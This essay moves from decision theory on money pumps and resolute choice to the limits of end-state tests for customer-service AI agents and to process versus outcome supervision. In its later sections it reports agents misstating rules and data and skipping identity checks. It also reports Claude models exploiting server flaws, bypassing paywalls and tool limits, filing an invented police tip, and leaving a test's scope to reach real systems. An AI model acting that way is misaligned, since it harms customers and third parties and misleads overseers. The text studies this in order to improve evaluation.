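Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain more precisely why a second toss would be unfair. If the mother tosses again only when Benjamin loses, his overall chance of the treat is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and Abigail's is 1/4. They also consider a harder case, in which honouring the toss means providing a slightly less valuable good. Suppose someone can give a good worth 100 to one person, or toss a coin between two others for a good worth 99. They think it is reasonable to prefer the toss, because it spreads the chances more evenly.

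But once the coin has landed, the loser has no chance left, and giving the good to the first person would produce 1 more unit of benefit. Someone who expects to switch at that point has no reason to toss at all. Bradley and Stefánsson respond that having a chance is a benefit in itself, even for the loser, and that switching would destroy it. The person tossing the coin therefore has a reason to honour the result and can rely on doing so. Honouring it violates separability if outcomes include only who gets how much, but not if they also include the chances people had.

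Bradley and Stefánsson don't extend this defence to the Allais choices. In both cases, someone who wants to avoid risk or regret can do so after the draw by taking the certain million. They therefore recommend taking the million both times. The agent can still prefer the riskier lottery when it has to choose before the draw, because choosing after the draw, with more information, is a different problem. On this account, an agent can have Allais's preferences without letting past risks influence its present choice.

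Gul and Lantto make a similar division. They propose a weaker condition than ignoring the past entirely. If the lottery an agent liked best at the start is still available, and nothing new has become available, it should still be an acceptable choice. The mother violates even this condition, because she refuses another toss when one is available. They set her case aside because it concerns fairness in allocating an indivisible prize, which they consider less relevant to a theory of choice under uncertainty.

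I think fairness is a much better reason than past risk for letting history affect a choice. Abigail has a claim on the treat because she won the toss, and granting Benjamin's request would take that claim away from her. Nobody gains such a claim when a gambler survives the first stage of a lottery.

### How a money pump works

The main argument for the conditions that usually accompany separability, such as transitive preferences, is that agents who violate them can lose money for nothing. Gustafsson illustrates this with an academic in 1955 who is considering three contracts. The academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it is more prestigious for only slightly less money. The academic prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full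 one, because that difference in pay is large enough to matter.

The academic starts with the full professorship and, like the pizza customer, is offered a circle of exchanges. For $20 each, the dean offers to exchange the full professorship for the assistant one, the assistant one for the associate one, and the associate one for the full one. After accepting all three, the academic has the original contract and $60 less.

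A little foresight can prevent this. Suppose the first two exchanges are free, the third costs $20, and the academic knows all this in advance. At the third offer, the academic would pay to exchange the associate professorship for the full professorship. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to the full professorship minus $20, which the academic likes less than the assistant professorship. So the academic accepts the first offer, refuses the second and keeps the assistant professorship without paying anything.

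Gustafsson then changes the offers so that foresight no longer helps:

| Offer | If the academic accepts | If the academic refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the full professorship but pays $20, and the offers stop | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | Gets the associate professorship, and the offers stop | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | Gets the assistant professorship | Keeps the full professorship for free |

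The academic again reasons backwards. At offer 3, the assistant professorship is better than the full one, so the academic would accept. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant professorships, and the academic would take the associate one. That makes offer 1 a choice between the associate professorship and the full professorship minus $20. The academic prefers the full professorship by more than $20, so they pay $20 for a contract they would have had for free if they had refused all three offers.

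The argument uses separability at offer 3, where the academic compares the two available contracts and gives no weight to having refused two earlier offers in order to keep the full professorship.

### Escaping with memory

An agent that remembers its trades can stop the first kind of pump even without foresight. When the dean asks for $20 to return the full professorship, the academic can recall having held it for free and refuse. They then keep the associate professorship and their money, but they prefer the contract they started with.

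With the revised offers, the academic needs a different kind of memory, because at offer 1 there are no trades to remember. They have to decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then remember that decision at offer 3. If they stick to it, they keep the full professorship and pay nothing.

Critics of money pumps therefore object that the argument assumes an agent without memory. This is slightly too strong, because the academic in Gustafsson's example may remember every offer perfectly. The argument assumes only that these memories give the academic no reason to choose differently. But the critics are right that circular preferences lead to the payment only when combined with separability, so an agent can avoid the payment by giving up either.

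McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, defends giving up separability through what he calls resolute choice. A resolute agent follows the plan it has adopted, even where it would have chosen differently without the plan. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, sets out the procedure. The agent lists every available plan, works out the chances of each outcome under each plan, picks the plan with the best overall chances, and follows it throughout. If the agent's preferences are circular, there may be no best plan, but a resolute academic can at least reject any plan that involves paying for a contract they could keep for free.

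Wakker also shows how far the past can then reach into the present. In a simplified version of his example, an agent tosses a coin and then faces the same choice whichever way it lands: $40 for certain, or an even chance of $100 or nothing. The agent values certainty more than expected utility theory allows, and its four plans have these values:

| | Gamble after tails | Take $40 after tails |
|---|---|---|
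| Gamble after heads | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| Take $40 after heads | 23.9 | 25.7 |

The best plan is to take $40 either way, because that removes all the risk. After heads, the agent should take the $40 if it would also have taken it after tails, but gamble if it would have gambled after tails. The right choice therefore depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose, which Wakker considers a drawback of giving up expected utility. He doesn't settle whether the drawback is too serious, and suggests that readers who dislike the result may blame resolute choice itself.

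### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice looks plausible only until someone explains how it works. He finds six explanations in the literature and rejects all of them as replies to money pumps:

| Approach | Why the academic refuses offer 3 | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | They follow the plan although they prefer to accept | Choosing against one's overall preference is irrational |
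| Revision | Adopting the plan changed their preferences | If they had to change their preferences, the old ones were at fault |
| Constraint | Adopting the plan made them unable to accept | People can still break their plans |
| Second-order | They have a higher-level preference for being steadfast | Overall preferences should already include this |
| Fine-grained | They count "kept to the plan" as part of the outcome | Having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it |
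| Conservative | They follow the plan unless they prefer not to | They do prefer not to, so they accept |

A defender of the counter-preferential approach could say that planning to refuse everything leads to a better result than not planning at all. Gustafsson agrees that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan at offer 1. But by offer 3, the choice is between following the plan and taking the assistant professorship, which the academic prefers, so the comparison with having no plan no longer applies.

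The objection to the constraint approach also concerns the tree. To make acceptance impossible, the academic would need an extra option at the start, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast before sailing past the Sirens. Gustafsson's original tree has no such option. If someone adds it, the dean can make it costly enough that the academic won't use it.

The conservative approach does better when an agent has no preference either way. Suppose an agent can't rank job A against job B, or against job B with $20 less pay. It turns down B, and later has to choose between A and the worse-paid version of B. Either choice seems permissible, but taking the worse-paid job leaves the agent with less than it could have had. A conservative agent that planned to take A sticks with A. Such cases matter for agents trained to be neutral about when they shut down. Gustafsson accepts that an agent may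 stick to its plan but denies that it must. He argues that the agent avoided planning for the worse-paid job only because the better-paid one was available, and now it isn't.

The fine-grained approach is the closest to a path-dependent objective, because the academic cares about how they came to have the contract. Gustafsson allows some such preferences, as his treatment of the mother shows, but he objects to caring about a plan, or about not being money-pumped, *for its own sake*. He regards a lost chance to keep something for free as a sunk cost.

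He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory, since it restricts what a rational agent can care about. A follower of Hume could therefore reject it, just as they could reject Broome's justifiers. Even if Gustafsson is right, his argument doesn't undermine the shop's rule about identity checks, because the shop has reasons for the rule that don't depend on anyone having once planned to follow it.

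### What is rationality supposed to serve?

Thoma questions whether acting against a preference is always irrational. Instrumental rationality means taking effective means to one's ends, and she asks which preferences define those ends. Those preferences might include ones about gambles themselves, or only ones about the outcomes that gambles can lead to.

Suppose preferences about gambles count. If the relevant gambles are those still open to Frieda after the draw, taking the certain million serves her ends, and her earlier preference for another lottery doesn't matter. If they are the gambles she faced at the start, she should take the risk as planned. Hammond's argument requires her to meet both standards, but Thoma finds no single account of her ends that supports both. If both kinds of preference count, Frieda may have to compromise between them, but she doesn't have to change them until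 they agree.

This view of ends would also make almost any choice hard to criticise. Someone who wanted certainty for its own sake could rationally pick a guaranteed prize over a gamble that paid more in every possible case.

Thoma therefore turns to the view that only outcomes count, which allows a better argument against Frieda. Suppose that in the second case she can pay $1 before the draw to commit herself to the gamble. At the start she prefers the riskier lottery, but she knows that without the commitment she would take the certain million, so she pays. Whichever ticket comes up, she has $1 less than if she had gambled without paying. Thoma agrees that this is a real failure.

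But Frieda can avoid the failure without changing her preferences, by not paying and then gambling when the time comes. Gambling would go against her preference for certainty at that moment, but if only outcomes matter, that preference isn't one of her ends. Thoma compares her to the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and must choose between 40 cookies and an even chance of 100 or none. Neither option is clearly the better way to get cookies, so rationality permits both. It likewise permits Frieda to gamble, and Thoma concludes that instrumental rationality doesn't require the independence axiom.

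Gustafsson and Thoma therefore disagree about whether an agent can be justified in overriding its preference when it chooses. Gustafsson argues that an agent's overall preference already includes everything it cares about, so nothing could justify overriding it. For Thoma, a preference between gambles may be just one of several acceptable ways to pursue the outcomes the agent wants.

Thoma's argument doesn't help the academic, though. The academic's preferences concern contracts they would receive for certain, so refusing offer 3 means acting against a preference about outcomes. Thoma says this seems irrational in cases of temptation, where an agent's preferences about outcomes change over time. Her argument shows that some agents can rationally keep to a plan they would now prefer to break, but not that circular preferences are rational.

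### Building an agent that keeps to its plans

These arguments don't limit what a designer can build. A program can store the plan "refuse all three offers", look it up at offer 3 and refuse. It keeps the full professorship and its $20, whichever of Gustafsson's six descriptions fits it best. According to Wakker, Machina and McClennen argued that people could carry out such a plan without a device to bind them, while the economist Robert Strotz suggested in 1956 that nobody could. Even if Strotz was right, a designer can supply the device.

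Gustafsson's objections look different to a designer who wants to prevent losses. He objects that revising one's preferences concedes the original ones were faulty, but the designer can accept that. He also objects that the constraint approach changes the decision tree, but a shop often wants that change. If the refund tool doesn't work until the identity check is complete, the agent can no longer skip the check. Gustafsson distinguishes money-pump arguments from practical schemes for taking people's money. He mentions evidence that people don't let themselves be pumped repeatedly, but he doesn't think it threatens his argument, since they may have learned to revise their preferences.

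Because of the same distinction, we can't use the theorems to predict behaviour. Even if rationality requires separability, a trained agent may violate it. An agent may also satisfy Hammond's conditions without calculating any utilities. In the discussion below Grilo's post, a commenter points out that such results show how we can represent an agent's choices, not how the agent has to make them.

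In practice, it is hard to decide how much of the past to consider. Wakker warns that a fully resolute agent may have to consider everything that could have happened but didn't. Machina suggests that an agent can ignore distant events once their influence has faded. A refund agent can be more selective, because the shop can specify which events matter.

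## What do tests that check only the end state miss?

Specifying which events matter helps only if someone checks whether they happened, which a comparison of final databases often can't do.

### What reaches the scorer

In one retail task from Yao and colleagues, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her the most money, but she wants to know both amounts. The task's designers specified one correct change to the database, returning the bottle and refunding a particular credit card. For full marks, the final database must show only that change, and the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64".

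| Fact about the run | Can it change the score? |
|---|---|
| Which item the agent returned, and to which card | Yes |
| Whether the agent's messages contain the two amounts | Yes |
| Whether Mei agreed before the agent made the return | No |
| Which customer records the agent opened | No |
| What else the agent told her | No |

These tests also miss failed attempts. If an agent tries to use a card that isn't on the customer's profile, the software returns an error and the database stays the same. If the agent then switches to the right card, it could still get full marks.

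### How many successes are corrupt?

Cao and colleagues measured how often agents pass these tests through corrupt success, which means reaching the correct end state while breaking a rule. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each retail and airline task, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 then judged every transcript using the rules and the correct solution.

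A success counted as clean only if the agent followed the rules, described them accurately, reported data correctly, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

| Agent | Original success rate | Clean success rate | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
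| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the original retail score, but their order reverses when only clean successes count. A shop that chose between them by end state alone would have picked the agent with more violations. GPT-5 scored highest of the three on both measures.

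A shop also needs an agent that works every time, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks, but all four successes were clean on only 24%. It had at least one clean success on 87% of the tasks. GPT-5 could therefore complete most tasks within the rules, but not consistently.

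Because the judge was a language model, Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes it had flagged as corrupt and agreed on 124. Some of its mistakes were about wording, such as treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different. In others, it blamed the agent for something the simulation had done. Removing the mistaken flags would lower Mistral-Large-3's airline rate only from 78% to about 75%.

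However, reading the flagged runs can't reveal violations that the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and this check wouldn't detect leniency towards them.

### Bad conduct or an incomplete end state?

The 131 airline cases contain 178 recorded violations, because a run could have more than one. Just over half, 95, were false statements about the airline's rules or about data. Another 50 concerned what the agent did or decided, such as offering compensation to a customer who didn't qualify. All three models had perfect scores for using the right customer's account and protecting personal data, so there is no sign in the study that these agents routinely served impostors.

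A fuller description of the end state would catch some of the false statements. In one case, a customer complaining about a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but transferred her to a human colleague with a note that called her a Gold member. GPT-5 got full marks because it had looked her up and left the database unchanged. Yet the colleague might have relied on the note and given her compensation she wasn't entitled to. The note still exists when the run ends, so a test could compare it with her profile without considering the order of events.

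In another case, Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that a flight left at 5 pm when it left at 11 pm. The customer's false belief is also part of the situation at the end of the run, although it isn't in the database.

The same run included a violation that could not be detected from the final booking. The customer had asked for the refund to go to a certificate. When the software rejected this, the agent sent the money to a gift card without asking again. The simulated customer's hidden instructions allowed a refund to the original payment method, which was the gift card, so the final database matched the target. As in run B, the agent guessed what the customer would accept and happened to be right.

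### Minor rules can produce high counts

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) report a higher rate of violations. They built AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check transcripts against them. They applied it to 424 runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect end-state score in 58 of its runs, and in 48 of those (83%) it broke at least one procedural rule.

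Breaking one minor rule is enough to produce nearly all of the 83%. The instructions told agents not to write to the customer in the same message as a tool call, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this in 128 of its 140 runs. Only 12 runs followed the rule, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect-scoring runs broke it. Some of them also broke other rules, but the 83% is not a rate of serious misconduct.

Other violations carried more risk. In 11 instances, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did arithmetic in its reply when it should have used a calculator tool. One of its sums, $248 + $259 = $507, was correct, but this habit makes it easier for a wrong total to reach a customer. More seriously, o4-mini changed accounts without the required authentication in 7 instances. The other two models never did this in the runs Sharma and colleagues examined.

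The end-state scores did not reflect that difference. GPT-4.1 passed 37.5% of its runs and o4-mini passed 38.6%. A shop that compared only these scores would have had a slight reason to choose o4-mini, which sometimes skipped the identity check.

Newer models have since replaced most of those tested in the two studies, so the rates don't measure how often current agents break rules. They still show that a test can give similar scores to agents that behave very differently.

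### Harm in runs that fail

If a safety test gives an agent a harmful request and checks only whether the agent achieved the harmful goal, a failed attempt gets the same result as a refusal.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, measured both unsafe actions and completed harmful goals for five models. On AgentHarm, a set of tasks involving online services and other tools, GPT-5.4-nano completed the harmful goal in 13.9% of runs but took at least one unsafe action in 51.5%. A test that checked only for the completed goal would have missed most of the runs with unsafe actions.

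The study was mainly about skills, which are reusable written instructions for a task. Zhang and colleagues gave agents skills for ordinary work that contained no harmful advice, then repeated the same harmful requests. Of 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 included an unsafe action with them. In 24 of those 50, the agent never completed the harmful goal. The counts match the results for one model, Qwen3-30B, so the exact proportions may not apply to the others. But all five models took unsafe actions more often with skills on all three sets of tasks.

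### Misconduct outside the simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar problems on real websites and systems. In some cases, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when they shouldn't have, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, or used URL-shortening services to avoid limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

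Access to restricted data is the clearest example of a problem with the route. If a test only compares the figure an agent finds with the correct one, an agent that bypasses a paywall gets the same score as one that had permission, because both report the same figure.

A test that checks only the end state can also miss effects outside the test. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts how Anthropic sent Claude Haiku 4.5 to random websites to complete tasks. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about a real unsolved homicide, invented an eyewitness account and submitted it as a tip. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until Anthropic found it in test logs on 28 September. A test that checked only whether the form went through would have counted this as a success, even though the model had left a false statement in police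 records.

*Anthropic이 공개한*, a Korean summary of the report, says most cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that couldn't complete a task as instructed worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. It also reports Anthropic's view that clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some failures, but that ambiguous tasks also arise every day in real use. Anthropic responded by cutting off web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

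Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers another model, Claude Mythos 5, which the UK's AI Security Institute had asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Checking only whether it had retrieved the data wouldn't show whether it had stayed inside the simulation. The rate doesn't describe ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models.

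Detecting this kind of conduct means searching transcripts, sometimes a very large number of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, in which the models also had internet access.

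It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others of similar or greater severity. A filter that takes little compute can make it practical to review routes on a large scale, but the review will miss anything the filter leaves out.

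### How grading the route goes wrong

Checking the route can also produce wrong results. AgentPex avoids the fixed lists of steps that Anthropic and Google warn against, but it has a similar weakness. For each task, a language model predicts a plan, and AgentPex marks down agents that depart from it. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly cancelled two conflicting flights for a customer but lost points because it didn't look up the reservations again afterwards, as the plan had predicted. A second look-up can be useful because a tool may fail without reporting an error, but the plan made it a requirement whether or not the airline did.

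AgentPex also marked down the same run because the agent remarked that the customer's itinerary now made more sense, and the instructions prohibited subjective comments. Few airlines would treat this as seriously as a skipped identity check. Sharma and colleagues warn that if a monitoring system reports every small slip alongside serious breaches, the people who read its reports will soon suffer from alert fatigue.

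Even a fairly accurate judge makes many mistakes when it checks many rules. For the airline tasks, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order of its actions. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation of each rule in 1% of runs, and these errors are independent. A run that breaks none of the 104 rules would then have only a 35% chance of avoiding a false report, compared with 97% if there were three rules.

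The rules can also overlap. AgentPex may list the ban on combining text with a tool call both as a rule about messages and as a rule about the order of actions, so the agent loses points twice for one mistake. Cao and colleagues avoid adding up penalties, but their all-or-nothing test treats every violation as equally bad, so an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as a prohibited payment does. They suggest weighting violations by risk in future work.

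Sometimes the test itself is at fault. In another airline task, a simulated customer with a family emergency asked GPT-5 to cancel a ticket, which the rules didn't allow. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel the ticket, change it or add insurance. It then offered a new booking for $186, which the rules did allow. The customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 had no chance to make the booking.

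The judge reported that the agent had failed to do what it promised, although the simulator had caused this. The end-state check gave full marks only because the conversation had ended early. If the agent had made the booking, the database would have changed and the score would have dropped to 0, because the designers had assumed that a good agent would refuse every request and do nothing else. GPT-5 did make one real mistake in the same run when it tried to transfer the customer to a human after she had told it not to.

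Tests that score only results can also make grading errors. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected answers such as "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%. Someone has to read transcripts to find out whether a test's failures are fair, whether it checks the end state or the route.

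### Combining an end-state check with a few hard rules

A shop can check the final database, add a few unbreakable rules about the agent's route, and leave everything else to the agent. The table compares this design with three simpler ones. The fixed list names only the expected steps, not the refund amount, and the "every rule" design also requires the correct end state.

| Run | End state only | Fixed list of steps | Every rule | End state and a few hard rules |
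|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both checks, then the refund | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Both checks, with an unexpected extra look-up | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Both checks, but text and a tool call in one message | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Both checks, then a refund of the wrong amount | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| B: a refund with no checks | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the last design rejects run B and the wrong refund without also failing an agent for a harmless difference in method.

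The end-state check remains necessary because a transcript doesn't always reveal a wrong result. Sharma and colleagues tested whether AgentPex's score for following the rules on messages predicted which runs would fail the end-state check. A randomly chosen failed run had a lower score than a randomly chosen successful run about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a cut-off of 65 out of 100, the score identified only 48% of the failed runs.

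Anthropic's sketch of a refund test is close to the combined design. Besides checking the final state and whether the agent verified the customer's identity, it requires a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation to the customer, and it limits the conversation to 10 turns. A language model also judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result clearly. But the sketch lists the required tool calls without specifying that the identity check must come before the refund. If the test only looks for both calls, an agent could pay first, verify afterwards and still pass.

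Ordinary software can check that order from the log of tool calls, but deciding whether the customer agreed usually requires a judge. For questions like this, Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each aspect of the run, comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, and allowing it to answer "Unknown" when it lacks enough information. A shop could send those cases to a person.

The remaining choice is how to combine the results into a score. A simple average lets good performance on many small points hide one serious violation. AgentPex tries to prevent this by giving its checks weights of 1, 2 or 3 and capping the total at the lowest score among the most important checks. The run with the cancelled flights, for instance, got 85 out of 100 because its messages included four subjective or overly polite phrases, and AgentPex counts the rules on messages among the most important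 checks.

But AgentPex places rules on the order of actions in the middle group, including its own example of verifying identity before changing an account. Suppose an agent skips that check, scoring 0 for the order of its actions and 100 for everything else. Its average across the five checks whose weights Sharma and colleagues give is 82, and no cap applies. Skipping the identity check would then lower the score by only 3 points more than a few overly friendly remarks would, though the total would fall further if the missing step also counted as a departure from the predicted plan. Capping the score protects customers only if the shop has put the right rules in the critical group.

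## Does rewarding the steps work better than rewarding the result?

A shop that has decided which violations are critical can use those judgements to train its agent as well as test it. Outcome supervision trains a model on the quality of its final result, while process supervision trains it on the quality of each step.

Suppose a customer returns three mugs that cost $8 each, and the shop deducts a single $4 fee. The refund should be 3 × 8 − 4 = $20. A model miscounts the mugs as four and starts from $32. It then deducts the fee three times, which leaves 32 − 12 = $20. The two $8 errors cancel, so the answer is right although both steps are wrong.

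| Solution | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 = 24, then 24 − 4 = 20 | Rewards the whole solution | Rewards both steps |
| 4 × 8 = 32, then 32 − 12 = 20 | Rewards the whole solution | Rewards neither step |
| 3 × 8 = 24, then 24 − 4 = 18 | Rewards nothing | Rewards only the multiplication |

Outcome supervision makes the miscount and the extra fees more likely to recur, and they won't always cancel. If a customer returns five mugs and the model counts one too many and charges a fee per mug, it gets 48 − 20 = $28 instead of $36.

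### The early experiments

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong. For each of the main models, people also checked the reasoning on 200 problems the model had answered correctly. In one case, a model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct total of 12.

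For outcome supervision, Uesato and colleagues showed the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained it on the ones that reached the right answer. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate human-written solutions.

At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers chose one by majority vote or with a verifier, a second model that scores solutions. They trained an outcome verifier to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, and a step verifier to predict whether people would judge the steps so far correct.

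| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as imitating people, and it needed only one to four tokens (pieces of text) of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But more of the right answers contained faulty steps. The size of that gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% of right answers with faulty steps would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

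The outcome verifier's scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Training the model on the solutions this verifier scored highest, rather than on those with the right answer, reduced the rate of faulty steps from 12.4% to 5.5%.

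"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" reports that a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct also learned to judge the steps. The paper cautions that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. An agent handling a payment can skip an identity check and still produce the correct balance, so a verifier trained on final balances would have little reason to mark it down.

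In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of a model's solutions and trained a verifier to predict their verdicts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%, and estimates that increasing training compute eightfold would have had the same effect. In the closest comparison from Uesato and colleagues, switching from the outcome verifier to the step verifier raised the share of correct answers only from 85.2% to 85.9%. So better supervision of the steps can also improve the results, but the gain varies a lot between experiments.

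### Step scores without human labels

Paying people to mark every step is expensive, so later methods derive the marks from final answers. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on final answers, then uses its score partway through a solution to estimate the chance of ending correctly. If the score falls sharply after a step, the method treats that step as the first error. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) gives each step a percentage instead of a 0 or 1, based on how often a model continuing from that step reaches the right answer.

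In the mug problem, either method would probably catch the miscount, since few solutions that start from four mugs end at $20. But the wrong deduction brings the chance of a right answer back to 100%, so it would get a high percentage score.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that rewarding each step by the chance of success after it can make a worse policy look best. Rewarding each step by how much it changes that chance avoids the problem.

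To see why, suppose a model can tackle a problem by trial and error, which succeeds 60% of the time, or by algebra. Algebra always works if the model gets the next step right, but the current model does so only 10% of the time, so it always uses trial and error. Training could teach it the algebra:

| Method and reward | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error, rewarded by the chance of success | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
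| Algebra done correctly, rewarded by the chance of success | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Trial and error, rewarded by the change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Algebra done correctly, rewarded by the change | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Algebra done correctly succeeds every time, but rewarding the chance of success gives trial and error a higher total, because its good chance of success is counted twice. Rewarding changes in that chance corrects this, since the changes add up to the final chance minus the 0.6 the model started with. Algebra then wins by 0.4, which is its true advantage. The sum telescopes in the same way as shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged.

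### Faster learning or a different goal

Rewarding the steps can help an agent reach a result sooner without changing which result is best. Suppose a lock opens when an agent enters the right sequence of 20 zeros and ones. If the agent learns only whether the lock opened, it may need more than a million attempts. If it also learns which digits were right, it can open the lock on its second attempt. The owner still cares only whether the lock opens, and could remove the feedback about digits once the agent knew the code.

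The shop has to include the identity check in the score, rather than use it as a learning aid of this kind, because it wants run A to be worth more than run B even after training ends.

The shop can do so without scoring every step. A judge could read the whole transcript of run B and give it −4 points when the conversation closes. That is still a single score, but it depends on the route. Much of the theory uses "outcome supervision" in this broader sense, where the learner receives only a run's total, which may include penalties for things that happened on the way. A theorem about such scores therefore doesn't show that checking the final database is enough.

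### How much one score per run can reveal

Jia and colleagues study learning from past runs when only the total reward of each run is available. Their method estimates a reward for each step so that the estimates for each run add up as closely as possible to its observed total. It then applies a standard learning algorithm to the data, using these estimates as the step rewards.

For example, in the shop's earlier scores, a checked refund followed by help with another order earned 2 points, a checked refund followed by closing the conversation earned 1, and an unchecked refund followed by help earned −3. The difference between 2 and 1 shows that helping is worth 1 point more than closing, and the difference between 2 and −3 shows that the checks are worth 5 points, although nobody scored them separately.

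Wrong estimates could cancel out, as the errors about the mugs did. A learner that overvalued the checks by 3 points and undervalued help by 3 would still predict the right total for a run with both, but it would be off by 3 points for a run with the checks and no help. The proof generalises this by showing that if many runs pass through the same state from different beginnings and go on to different endings, errors that cancel in one combination will show up in another.

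The error in predicting how well a new policy will do is at most roughly proportional to

*H*^(3/2) × √(*C*/*n*),

where *H* is the number of steps in a run and *n* the number of runs in the data. *C* measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio between how often that policy takes some action in some state and how often the data contain it. To keep the error fixed, the number of runs has to grow at most in proportion to *H*³*C*. Learning from step scores depends on *C* too, so the extra cost of seeing only totals is at most some power of the run's length.

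Many researchers had expected rewarding only the result to have a much larger disadvantage, because they compared how often whole runs occur under the policy and in the data. Suppose the data contain runs of 20 steps with a random choice between two actions at each step, and the state records only the step number. A policy that always picks the same action takes it twice as often as the data do, so *C* is 2. But the policy produces the same complete run every time, while that run appears in the data only once in 2²⁰ runs on average, so the ratio for whole runs is about a million.

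The result depends on several assumptions:

- The learner works from runs that someone has already collected, and those runs cover the relevant states and actions well.
- Each total is the sum of step rewards that depend only on the current state and action.
- The true reward function is among the candidates the learner considers.

Some objectives about the route, such as sending one email and one text, cannot be expressed as step rewards unless the state includes more of the history.

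Language models raise a different difficulty because their state is usually all the text so far. Different beginnings then never lead to the same state, and *C* grows to the ratio for whole runs. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for direct preference optimisation, a common way to train language models on comparisons between answers. The theorem is more useful to a shop that can summarise the history compactly, for example with the three-state machine for its refund rule.

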